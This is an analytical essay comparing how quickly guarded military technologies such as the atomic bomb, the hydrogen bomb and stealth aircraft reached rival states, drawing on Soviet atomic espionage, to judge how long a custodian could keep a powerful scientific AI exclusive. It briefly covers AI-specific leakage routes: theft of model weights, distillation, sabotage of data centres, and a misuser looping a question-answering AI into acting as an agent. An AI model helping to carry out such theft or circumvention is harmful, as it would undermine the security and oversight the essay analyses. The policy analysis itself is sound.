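# How quickly guarded strategic technologies have spread to rival states, and what the record implies for keeping a scientific AI exclusive

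## The claim that exclusive control cannot last, and how to test it

A state that gets ahead in a technology usually tries to keep it from other states. A guarded technology is one whose holder does this through secrecy, export controls or limits on who may use it. A state has a monopoly while it is the only one with a working version. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Some other monopolies ended within about a year, and others lasted for decades.

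Part of the current argument about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns the same problem. Suppose that one body, perhaps a company, a government or an international agency, holds an AI system so good at science that whoever uses it gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. That body, the system's custodian, can vet its staff, isolate its computers and refuse to sell access. The claim is that the capability will reach the custodian's rivals no matter how it is guarded. People who say this mean different things by it, and some of those things are much harder to show than others, even though the history of the atomic bomb makes the claim sound almost obvious.

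### Why an AI that only answers questions needs guarding

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system in detail, as a proposal for making AI safer. The leading AI companies are building agents, which plan and act in the world to reach goals. The proposed system, called Scientist AI, would be non-agentic, meaning that it would only explain and predict and would have no goals to pursue in the world. Its world model would generate theories that could explain the available data, and its inference machine would use those theories to estimate how probable each answer to a question is, given some context. Both parts would keep an explicit account of uncertainty, to guard against overconfident answers. A user could ask for the reasons behind an answer, and then for the reasons behind those. The system is meant to speed up research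 in fields such as medicine, check the actions that riskier AI agents propose, and help people build still more capable AI safely.

The design mainly addresses the danger that an AI will escape human control by acting for itself. It does much less to stop a person from misusing what the AI tells him. Bengio and colleagues concede that a bad actor could ask the system how to build a dangerous new weapon, and could even turn it into an agent by asking what to do, doing it, and feeding the results back in. Even an AI that is safe by design therefore needs someone to guard it against misuse, and Bengio and colleagues propose technical guardrails, laws, and security around the system.

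In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". They warn of a "strategic monopoly", in which one state's lead overturns even the nuclear balance. One of their examples is a method of locating submarines, which would expose the nuclear missiles that a state expects to survive a first strike. An AI could provide this advantage by solving a hard technical problem, without taking any action itself, if the state had a navy to use the solution.

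A scientific AI that only answers questions would still leave construction to people, and construction is slow and expensive. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord puts scientific work at only 8% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme. About two thirds of the money went on constructing facilities. But a missing insight could hold up a whole programme. German physicists mismeasured the properties of graphite, which they could have used in a reactor, and never found the mistake, though one correct answer would have fixed it. A scientific AI could plausibly be decisive by supplying such an answer, but the advantage would probably arrive more slowly than with a system that also ran the factories.

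### Three versions of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that rivals eventually get the capability. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for something close to this, though they give no dates. They call nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many actors have a capability, "infeasible to enforce" for AI. The term comes from nuclear policy. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, which led to the 1968 treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build capable AI models is already widespread and that well-funded states can easily afford the training. They add that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost for everyone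 else, so monitoring large data centres becomes less and less effective.

Even people who favour controls accept much of the claim that exclusive control cannot last. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, yet they write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use". But a custodian learns very little from the claim that control will eventually end, because it is consistent with a monopoly of either thirty days or thirty years.

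Kapoor and Narayanan make a stronger claim in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they write that adversaries, especially nation-states, "can match frontier capabilities within months". They point out that nuclear controls could rely on enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck, and they see no equivalent for AI. They also observe that publicly available models trail the best ones by at most a few months. That gap partly reflects how companies behave today, since some sell access to their best models and others publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. A custodian who did neither would be in a different position, for which Kapoor and Narayanan give no separate estimate.

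Ord reaches a similar view from the history of the atomic bomb. He suggests that even a group with security as tight as that of Los Alamos, the secret American weapons laboratory, would lose its key ideas in "roughly 2 months to 2 years", and that rival teams would then be only just behind. He presents it as a guess that spying will continue to succeed, and he raises the main objection himself, which is that only the Soviet Union among the wartime powers spied this well, and it had unusual help from a large existing network and many foreign communist sympathisers. His conclusion that rivals would be only just behind also doesn't follow from the loss of key ideas alone, because ideas leak faster than capabilities. Soviet intelligence had a very detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by October 1945, but the first Soviet test was still almost four years away.

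Another claim is that no arrangement can lengthen the delay enough to matter, though it is hard to find anyone who asserts this without qualification. Kapoor and Narayanan come close when they write that any nonproliferation regime for AI "would face constant erosion". But the crucial step in their argument is conditional. If such a regime can add a few months at most, they argue, governments should put their effort into resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from attacks. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. They also describe what serious enforcement would take, including licences for developers and limits on published models, and much of their objection is to the burdens it would impose.

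Hendrycks and colleagues are blunter about superpowers, heading one passage "Superpower-Proof Information Security Is Implausible". They argue that shutting out the best intelligence services could take years of extreme effort and would deprive a country of much of its talent. By their account, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies. A government would have to remove many of them and move the remaining researchers to an isolated site, and even then they expect the attempt to fail. They do consider controls worthwhile against terrorists, because the controls give society time to prepare. An arrangement that cannot keep out a superpower may therefore still be well worth having against a small group.

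Hendrycks and colleagues argue that instead of copying the system, a rival that fears being left behind can sabotage the project by hacking or, at the extreme, by attacking the data centre. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. If they are right, a custodian could lose its monopoly, or never get one, without any rival acquiring the capability. That outcome would not be evidence that the technology spreads.

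The clearest defender of exclusive control is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he agrees that existing security was hopeless and that China could simply steal the key algorithms, but he argues for locking down the laboratories, keeping a "healthy lead" for the United States and its allies, and using that lead to build an international nonproliferation regime. He does not promise that the lead would be permanent, and he expects China to compete hard by building more power plants and data centres. "A 2 year vs. a 2 month lead could easily make all the difference," he writes, because whoever held a two-year lead could stop for six months to check that their system was safe.

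Aschenbrenner thinks that even a lead of months could be decisive if AI improves fast enough, while Kapoor and Narayanan see a delay of only a few months as a reason to spend the effort elsewhere. They could agree on the length of the delay and still disagree about whether it was enough. They might also disagree about the length, which depends partly on whether AI has a chokepoint, a scarce input that nobody can build it without. Hendrycks and colleagues say it does, because advanced AI chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and they want governments to track the chips like enriched uranium.

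### Counting the delay

Much of the history for testing these claims comes from three military technologies. A fission bomb, the original type of atomic bomb, releases energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei in a chain reaction. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse, and can be far more powerful. Stealth aircraft have shapes and surface materials that reflect very little energy back to radar, so defenders detect them late or not at all.

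For each technology, the figure of interest is the lag between the first state's achievement and a rival's equivalent. The lag depends heavily on what counts as equivalent. One could count from first demonstration to first demonstration, which for a bomb means the first test. One could instead count until first service use, when the rival's armed forces have the weapon ready, or until comparable numbers, when the rival has enough weapons to offset the holder's stock.

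The measured lag can depend heavily on which milestone is counted. Ord dates the American hydrogen bomb to 1952 and the Soviet one to 1953, but adds that the 1953 device got most of its power from fission and that the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955. The lag between first tests is therefore one year or three, depending on which Soviet device counts. Britain acquired long-range Polaris missiles in 1968 by buying them from the United States, and a purchase puts a weapon into service without giving the buyer the ability to make it. A single successful test is also weak evidence of an arsenal. At the end of the Second World War, the United States was producing only enough uranium for one Hiroshima-type bomb every two months.

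The same milestones apply fairly well to AI. A demonstration would be a rival's model matching the custodian's on a set of test questions. Service use would be the rival's scientists relying on the model in their daily work. Comparable numbers would mean having enough chips to run as many copies as the custodian runs. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend on its supply of chips as well as on the quality of its AI. A rival that stole the weights could reach the demonstration almost at once and still be years away from having enough chips.

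A long lag is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the technology was hard to copy or that nobody tried very hard. Aschenbrenner puts stealth among the technologies where a lead is "highly desirable, but not strictly necessary", since a state can make up for its absence with other strengths. A rival that believed its survival depended on a scientific AI would presumably try harder to copy it.

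How far this record applies to AI is disputed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology while a bomb is a weapon, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies play a large part in developing AI. Hatz replies that a comparison can teach something even where the two cases differ, for instance by showing why a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software. That seems right here, provided the comparison examines each channel through which a technology spreads separately and does not assume that AI will take as many years to spread as nuclear weapons did.

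### How a guarded technology gets out

Espionage is the most familiar channel, in which agents or hackers steal the secret from its holder. With AI, the obvious target is the file of weights, since anyone who copies it can run the model, given enough computing hardware. In independent rediscovery, a rival invents the same thing without the holder's secret information. This can happen very quickly once the groundwork is public. Ord reports that when news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week.

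Reverse engineering is working out how to build a device by taking apart a captured, interned or purchased example. The nearest equivalent in AI is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs to give it some of the same abilities. Governments also deliberately transfer technology to allies or customers. Britain sent the United States the MAUD report, its wartime study of the atomic bomb, which was ahead of American work at the time. Emigrants and defectors carry tacit knowledge, skill gained through practice that documents do not fully convey. Jewish scientists whom Hitler had driven out of Europe strengthened the American bomb programme.

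Two further channels are easy to overlook because they involve no theft or sale. The first is scientific publication. The German chemist Otto Hahn, who discovered fission in December 1938, published the finding almost immediately, despite his worries about the Nazi regime. The second is the knowledge that a technology works. Ord counts this single bit of information among the most important secrets of the period, because governments hesitate to pay for a huge project that may fail. Hiroshima removed that doubt for everyone, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme straight afterwards. A custodian who uses a scientific AI to visible effect likewise shows rivals that the technology works.

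These channels usually operate at the same time, so it is hard to say how much any one of them contributed. The useful measure is the time saved, meaning how much earlier a rival succeeded than it would have without a given channel. This can only be estimated, because we can't observe what would have happened without the channel. The claim that no arrangement matters depends on how much time was saved. Perfect security against spies would have delayed a rival by however long its spies saved it. If that was a few months, security would have made little difference, but if it was ten years, the claim would be false for that technology.

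## How long the monopolies lasted

We need to know how long the monopolies lasted to judge how much time spying or any other channel saved a rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed dates for several of them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Ord based a shorter table of three weapons and five countries on that list. Ord gives only years and doesn't always say what happened in them, so the table below gives the event behind each date. It also adds four technologies, using the dates commonly given in histories of them.

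| Technology | Event counted | First state | First rival | Lag | Later holders, from Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | First test | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 4 years 6 weeks | Britain 1952, France 1960, China 1964 |
| Hydrogen bomb | First test of any thermonuclear device | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months | Britain 1957, China 1967, France 1968 |
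| Hydrogen bomb | First two-stage test | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years | – |
| Satellite | First in orbit | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 months | – |
| Intercontinental missile | First service | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | about 1 year | Britain 1968 (bought), China 1971, France 1985 |
| Nuclear submarine | First voyage under nuclear power | United States, January 1955 | Soviet Union, July 1958 | 3 years 6 months | – |
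| Multiple-warhead missile | First service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 5 years | – |
| Stealth aircraft | First service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | about 34 years | – |

A thermonuclear device uses fusion, which in a two-stage bomb happens in a separate stage. A multiple-warhead missile carries several warheads that can strike different targets.

### How fast the superpowers matched each other

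The fission bomb monopoly is the easiest to measure. It lasted four years and 44 days, from the American test on 16 July 1945 to the Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The hydrogen bomb monopoly lasted nine months if the disputed Soviet device of August 1953 counts as a hydrogen bomb, and three years if only the two-stage bomb of November 1955 does.

For intercontinental missiles, the choice of milestone even changes which country was first. Ord's dates, 1959 for the United States and 1960 for the Soviet Union, fit when each country first had missiles ready for use. But the Soviet Union had already tested one successfully in August 1957, as the online essay *Are you really in a race?* notes, and no American missile flew its full range until 15 months later, in November 1958.

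The median lag in the table is three and a half years, whichever date I use for the hydrogen bomb. The mean is about seven years, but without stealth it falls to under three. I wouldn't call either figure a typical lag, because six of the seven technologies come from a race between the same two countries from 1945 to 1975.

The shortest lags are also poor evidence of how quickly secrets get out. American engineers already had rockets and satellites in preparation when the Soviet Union launched its first satellite, so better Soviet security could not have stopped them from launching their own four months later. Secrecy would likewise gain very little time for a custodian whose rivals were close to finishing a similar AI.

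A lag is also different from the time a rival needs to do the work. Ord counts six and a half years from the discovery of fission in December 1938 to the first American bombs. Soviet scientists started from the same published discovery and took ten years and eight months, about 60% longer. Their official programme began in 1939, but the government gave it much lower priority after the German invasion of 1941, and in 1943 it still had only about 20 scientists. So the four-year lag doesn't show that a country could build a bomb from nothing in four years.

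The American lead lasted far longer if measured until the Soviet Union had a comparable number of warheads. In his thesis *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, the US Air Force intelligence officer Mark Brow (2017) puts the American stock of strategic warheads in 1960 at 3,127 and the Soviet stock at 354. Eleven years after the first Soviet test, the United States still had nearly nine times as many. Brow doubts that this lead mattered much, because each side could soon destroy the other. His argument is reasonable for a weapon that deters by threatening cities, but it would be weaker for a scientific AI, because running nine times as many copies could mean doing far more research.

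### The strongest rival and everyone else

The Soviet Union was the rival with the most resources and the strongest motive, and other states took much longer. In Ord's table, counting from 1945, the lag for the fission bomb was 7 years for Britain, 15 for France and 19 for China. The average is about 11 years with the Soviet Union included. For the hydrogen bomb, the lag was 5 years for Britain, 15 for China and 16 for France. China tested a hydrogen bomb before France did, although its first fission test came four years after France's.

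These averages include only states that succeeded. By a rough count in the online essay *some examples of technology timelines*, 34 countries have tried to get a nuclear bomb and nine have succeeded. The other 25 have no lag to record. If they were included, the median lag would be undefined, because more than half of the states that tried never got a bomb. Some of the 25 could not build one and others decided to stop, so the count doesn't measure difficulty alone.

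The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, but most states have gone without nuclear weapons for eighty. The short monopoly supports the claim that a superpower will catch up with a technology's custodian. The long absence of nuclear weapons in most states is evidence against extending that claim to every state that might want the technology, although it resulted from treaties and political pressure as well as secrecy.

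### Brow's comparison of radar, the bomb and stealth

Brow tries to explain why some advantages last longer than others. He compares British and German early-warning radar around the start of the Second World War, American and Soviet atomic weapons, and American stealth aircraft. In each case he looks at four variables:

- the political context, meaning how many great powers there were and how they competed
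- scientific capacity, industry and resources
- security, meaning how well a state hid its work
- what he calls systemic integration, meaning how well a state fitted the technology into its forces and strategy

He writes that Britain had an advantage of about nine months in 1940, that the American atomic advantage ended in 1949, and that the stealth advantage lasted from the mid-1980s to 2002.

These three lengths measure different things. For the atomic bomb, Brow counts until a rival tests its own. For stealth, he counts until rivals have defences good enough to weaken the advantage, whether or not they have stealth aircraft themselves. He rejects March 1999, when Serbian forces shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft, as the end date, and attributes that loss partly to poor planning. He chooses 2002 because new Chinese and Russian defences were appearing by then and because a Washington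 think tank published its first papers on them that year, though a publication date is weak evidence of when an advantage ended.

Britain never had a monopoly on radar. Brow himself says that German radars were more accurate and more mobile. Britain's advantage came from linking its cruder radars to a central command that could send fighters where they were needed. The case therefore helps show how to exploit a technology, but not how long a state can keep one to itself.

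The US monopoly on stealth aircraft lasted about 20 years or more than 30, depending on which events mark its start and end. Brow counts nearly twenty years, from the mid-1980s to 2002. The count is also 20 years if it starts in 1991, when the F-117 proved itself in the Gulf War, and ends in 2011, when China's J-20 stealth fighter first flew. But that compares a weapon proven in battle with a prototype. Counting from one aircraft's entry into service to the other's gives 34 years, from the F-117 in 1983 to the J-20 in 2017. (Brow writes that the United States had no operational stealth aircraft in the mid-1980s, but the F-117 was already secretly in service by then.) The 34-year figure is the one to compare with the atomic bomb, because it runs until a rival had the same kind of weapon.

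Brow concludes that integration and an unstable political context matter most, and that security can lengthen an advantage only slightly. If he is right about security, a custodian would gain little from secrecy. But his own cases suggest that security mattered quite a lot. He credits secrecy with preserving the stealth advantage until 1991 and with lengthening Britain's advantage in radar, and he says that Soviet spies considerably shortened the atomic monopoly.

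His figures for national capacity, which are more revealing, come from the Composite Index of National Capability. The index measures a country's share of the world's military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, energy use, population and urban population. The American share was 38% at the end of the Second World War and the Soviet share was about 12% in 1946, but the Soviet Union still caught up in four years. In the 1980s the Soviet share was 16–17% and the American share 12–13%, but the Soviet Union chose to spend on air defence and fielded no stealth aircraft. Size alone evidently did not determine how long a monopoly lasted. However, the index is based on measures such as steel production and population, so it is a poor guide to the quality of a country's engineers.

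Brow's three cases are too few to separate the effects of four variables. Each case also comes from a different international order, with several great powers in 1940, two after 1945 and one after the Cold War. Brow suggests that advantages are short when two superpowers watch each other closely and longer when there is only one. That may be right, but he has one example of each, and the technologies also differed in cost, difficulty and purpose. Three cases also cannot support his claim that they are "representative of the whole of technological innovation".

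### What forecasters expected

The people guarding the atomic bomb mostly expected their monopoly to last much longer than it did. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed the monopoly would last at least twenty years, according to Brow. As late as 1948 he argued in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, the skills and the number of scientists to come close. The civilian scientists at Los Alamos were more accurate. In September 1945 they pointed out that the bomb rested on no new fundamental principles and concluded that other countries could probably build one "within a few years".

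Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that three years of analysis at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) made its forecast of the first Soviet bomb more precise but less accurate. In October 1946 CIA analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted that it could come before 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They called even mid-1950 only "remotely possible" (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reproduced by Atomic Archive). They repeated the forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

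Accounts differ on when the CIA, in July 1949, expected the first Soviet atomic bomb. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* reports that the 1948 and 1949 estimates both gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. A reviewer in *Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues), a discussion of a book on atomic espionage, writes that the July 1949 estimate ruled out a bomb before mid-1951. The two accounts can be reconciled because the first gives the most probable date and the second the earliest possible one. A State Department official's covering note to the July estimate gives mid-1950 as the earliest possible date, and mid-1951 only if the Soviet Union relied entirely on reactors that used heavy water, which was scarce.

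A bomb in mid-1953 would have meant a lag of eight years from mid-1945, about twice the actual lag. Groves's forecast was nearly five times the actual lag. British intelligence made the closest official forecast, January 1951, which was still more than a year late.

Steury traces the CIA's mistake largely to uranium. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's high-grade ore, and analysts relying on prewar geological surveys estimated that the Soviet Union had little. In 1947 they learned that a German factory was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of a purified metal that had no plausible non-nuclear use in such quantities. American producers made 3–5 tons a year. The analysts inferred from the shipments that the Soviet Union was planning two large reactors, but they kept their forecast because they believed it could not have enough uranium to run them. Soviet miners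 were already working deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about.

In June 1947 the analysts also assumed that Soviet scientists had reached roughly the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942, and added the time the Americans had needed from there to build a bomb. They underestimated how much the Soviet Union could gain from published information, spies, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb would work. The custodian of a scientific AI could easily make the same mistake by assuming that rivals must repeat every step of its work.

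Prejudice probably contributed too. Jackson and colleagues describe a widespread belief that Soviet science was backward and that an authoritarian state would struggle to innovate. Gallagher suggests that officials who preferred competition with the Soviet Union to cooperation had a reason to keep supporting the forecast of slow Soviet progress. But the Soviet Union was also extremely hard to spy on, so even officials with better judgement would have lacked some of the evidence.

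A custodian's estimate of its own lead could be badly wrong in either direction, since past holders have overestimated their rivals as well as underestimated them. Allied scientists greatly overestimated the German bomb programme during the war, and American officials overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s, after the surprise of 1949. Brow quotes an American assessment from 1984 that a Soviet stealth aircraft, if anyone was developing one, would probably not be deployed until the 1990s. Russia's stealth fighter was still not operational in 2017.

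### Which cases get counted

The technologies on lists like Bostrom's are famous largely because they mattered to the Cold War. Rivals wanted them badly and spent heavily to get them. After Hiroshima, the Soviet leadership told the scientific head of its bomb project to build the weapon quickly, whatever the cost. Less important secrets probably lasted longer on average, because fewer people were trying to get them. The lists also omit any secrets that rivals never discovered.

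The lists are also biased in the other direction, because a technology that several countries develop at about the same time never becomes known as a monopoly, even one that lasted a few weeks. Radar is an example, since Britain and Germany each developed it in the 1930s without knowing how far the other had got. I see no way to tell from the lists which bias is larger.

States that tried and failed are also easy to forget. Ord notes that all five major powers in the Second World War worked on an atomic bomb. Germany and Japan lost the war without one, and his table of dates covers France and China instead. States that never tried distort the record in the opposite direction by making monopolies look harder to break, as when the Soviet Union chose air defence over stealth.

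Finally, some monopolies have not ended, so their total length is unknown. Only the United States has landed people on the Moon, and by 2026 that monopoly had lasted 57 years, although it owes more to cost than to secrecy. The stealth monopoly was also still running in 2000, and a study done then should have listed it as "at least 17 years". Omitting it would have removed the longest case from the list, and listing it as 17 years would have understated its eventual length by half.

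## Espionage and the Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union was receiving British atomic secrets by 1941, eight years before its first test, and American ones by 1943. It took four years to catch up with the United States. Without its spies it would probably have taken longer, though historians' estimates of the extra time range from none to about three years.

### What the spies passed on

The first important document, a summary of Britain's MAUD report on the atomic bomb, came from London in September 1941. Ord notes that Soviet officials had it at about the same time as American scientists, perhaps slightly earlier, because the head of the American programme had filed his copy away without showing the scientists.

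The table lists five of the most important spies, mostly with Ord's dates. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, produced the project's enriched uranium.

| Spy | Position | What he passed on | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister | Summary of the MAUD report | September 1941 |
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British programme, at Los Alamos from August 1944 | Probably the news that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb | March 1943 |
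| Klaus Fuchs | As above | Very detailed description of the plutonium bomb | June or October 1945 |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | Description of the plutonium bomb | October 1944 |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | Details of the detonating mechanism | September 1945 |
| George Koval | Radiation officer at Oak Ridge | Details of the detonating mechanism | Probably 1945 |

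The news about plutonium was especially valuable because it pointed to a cheaper route to a bomb. In the American programme, the uranium bomb cost about three times as much as the plutonium bomb.

The sources disagree about when Fuchs described the plutonium bomb. A 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the fullest history of the Soviet programme in English, gives Holloway's date as June 1945. Ord gives October. Both may be right. *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, on the Atomic Archive website, says that a detailed plan of the bomb went to Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, in October, so Fuchs could have handed over the description in June and Beria received it four months later. If so, a stolen secret can take months to reach the people in a rival state who can use it.

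The list of spies is also incomplete. According to Ord, a physicist known only as "Perseus" supplied 237 summaries of secret American research papers in the spring of 1943. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, passed on documents and uranium samples. In 2019, the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified another spy in the project, Oscar Seborer, whose role had been hidden for 70 years (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019).

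Soviet intelligence collected thousands of pages of material. In September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, wrote that the latest batch he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages. Yakov Terletsky, a physicist who joined the secret police's atomic intelligence department after the war, found about 10,000 pages in its safes. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what the case implies for AI, argues that this much material can convey detailed engineering as well as simple ideas. Soviet intelligence had plant designs from Oak Ridge, for example.

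### How the secrets reached Soviet scientists

During the war Kurchatov read the intelligence reports but could not show them to his colleagues. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's findings, he instead proposed promising lines of research and suggested ideas in meetings and seminars, and other physicists then did the research themselves. Roald Sagdeev, a Soviet physicist of a later generation, repeated a legend that Kurchatov would compare a colleague's new formula with the American papers in his safe and, if it was wrong, send the colleague away to try again. If the story is true, Kurchatov used American results to check Soviet scientists' work as well as to save them work.

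Kurchatov and other scientists also prepared questions for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had taken part in theoretical discussions for the Manhattan Project. Terletsky visited Bohr in November 1945 to ask them. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II*, which reproduces a translation of the conversation, argues that Bohr supplied the missing information for the Soviet bomb. That seems unlikely, because Bohr told Terletsky that he had never seen a plant and could not give exact numbers, and Beria already had the much more detailed plan from Los Alamos.

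Soviet scientists could not simply trust what the spies sent. Beria suspected from the start that the reports were disinformation meant to make the Soviet Union spend heavily on work with no future. A hoax seemed less likely because both Fuchs and Hall had supplied the plutonium design. But a mistake could still be disastrous for the scientists, because Stalin and Beria had a list of project leaders to arrest if the test failed. Kurchatov's deputy Yuli Khariton and his colleagues therefore checked everything in Fuchs's description themselves.

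For much of the war, the Soviet programme was also too small to make full use of the information it had. In his letter to Beria of 29 September 1944, Kurchatov called the state of Soviet uranium work "completely unsatisfactory", contrasted it with the huge effort abroad, and asked Beria to order an effort worthy of the country. He mentioned the 3,000 pages in the same letter, so he wasn't short of information.

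The programme grew to full scale only after Hiroshima, which came 29 months after news of the plutonium route had arrived. According to Kurchatov's notes, Stalin told him in January 1946 not to look for the cheapest methods and promised "the broadest, utmost assistance". By 1950 the CIA thought that as many as 460,000 people might be working on the Soviet bomb. Holloway writes that espionage would have played an even greater part if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to it during the war.

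### Why American security failed

Soviet spies made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Most were motivated by ideology. Fuchs had been a Communist Party activist in Germany, fled to Britain after the Nazis took power, and offered his information to a fellow German communist. Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York. He said he wanted to keep the Soviet Union from becoming "a power subjected to blackmail" at the peace conference.

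Soviet recruiters rarely offered physicists money. According to Ord, they found it more effective to appeal to the good of the world. Their pool of sympathisers included an estimated 150 members of communist cells at the University of Cambridge alone. An employer can adjust pay and punishments, but these have much less influence on someone who believes he is preventing a war.

The alliance with Britain gave Soviet intelligence a way into the Manhattan Project. According to the Nuclear Museum, Soviet officers failed for several years to contact any of the people in America whom Moscow had initially named. For a time, most of their information about the project came from Britain, which was exchanging information with the United States. Britain then sent a delegation of scientists to work in American laboratories, including Fuchs, who went to Los Alamos. The project's security therefore depended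 on Britain's choice of staff as well as America's.

The Soviet Union was also an ally, so a spy could easily tell himself that he was helping a friend. The United States was already sending it vast amounts of goods and industrial information under Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime aid. Soviet officials called the stolen material "Super Lend-Lease" and flew it out through the same airfield used for Lend-Lease shipments. They also officially requested reactor materials, including a kilogram of purified uranium. American officials agreed but deliberately sent impure uranium.

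American counter-intelligence was badly organised to catch him. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and army intelligence shared responsibility for detecting espionage but were hostile to each other. Military intelligence regarded Germany as the main enemy, and General Groves was anxious to hide the project's budget from Congress. After the war he told Congress that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than on finding disloyal employees. They largely succeeded in keeping the project secret from the Axis powers and the American public.

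*"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) describes a page from the project's internal history, written in 1944, that praises the skill of the security staff, one of whom worked as a hotel clerk for over two years. The page also claims that prompt action had prevented spies from passing on any substantial amount of information, but by then the Soviet Union had been receiving American atomic secrets for at least a year.

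Stricter vetting would have excluded talented people, since many of the world's best scientists had some sympathy for the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the project could not be choosy. This is a convincing argument against excluding everyone with left-wing views, but a weaker excuse for admitting Fuchs and Hall, since the project might well have managed without either of them. However, security officers had no reliable way to tell which sympathisers would become spies.

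Detection came too late to protect the monopoly. American codebreakers eventually decrypted Soviet cables that pointed to Fuchs, but a history from Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge, dates his capture to January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test. The cables also exposed Hall, but he did not confess, and the American government let him go rather than reveal that it was reading Soviet messages. An organization guarding a technology therefore has little reason to think it is free of spies just because it has not caught any.

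### How much time the spying saved

Ord gives the common estimate of the time espionage saved the Soviet programme as one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes, in *Dark Sun* (1995), estimates two, mainly because the programme learned of the plutonium route through espionage in March 1943. He assumes it would otherwise have learned of the route in August 1945, when the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of its own project.

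Rhodes's estimate holds only if no Soviet physicist would have thought of plutonium in the meantime and the programme made good use of the 29 months it gained. Kurchatov began designing a reactor in 1943, but he had very little uranium and few scientists until after Hiroshima. A good part of the head start was probably wasted, so the early news would have saved less than two years.

Holloway reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. Espionage would then have saved it between 16 months and a little over three years. He points out that the country already had strong physicists, radiochemists and engineers, and that its research between 1939 and 1941 had gone a long way towards working out the conditions for a chain reaction. This expertise also helped Soviet scientists use the stolen reports well. These are good reasons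 to think the Soviet Union would have built a bomb within a few years anyway, but they don't establish whether it would have done so in 1950 or 1952. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which broadly accepts Holloway's dates, concedes that they seem to be a subjective guess.

Forecasts from the 1940s provide a rough check on how much time espionage saved, because most of the forecasters did not know how much the spies had taken. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes an assessment by physicists who expected other countries to need five years from 1946, or until about 1951, to build a bomb. The physicist Arthur Compton, who had run one of the Manhattan Project's main laboratories, said in 1948 that it would take until at least 1952 and that he wouldn't be surprised if it took until 1970. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, about two years before the 1951 forecast,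 which fits the usual estimates of the time saved. But some forecasters misjudged Soviet science and uranium supplies, so espionage cannot account for all of their error.

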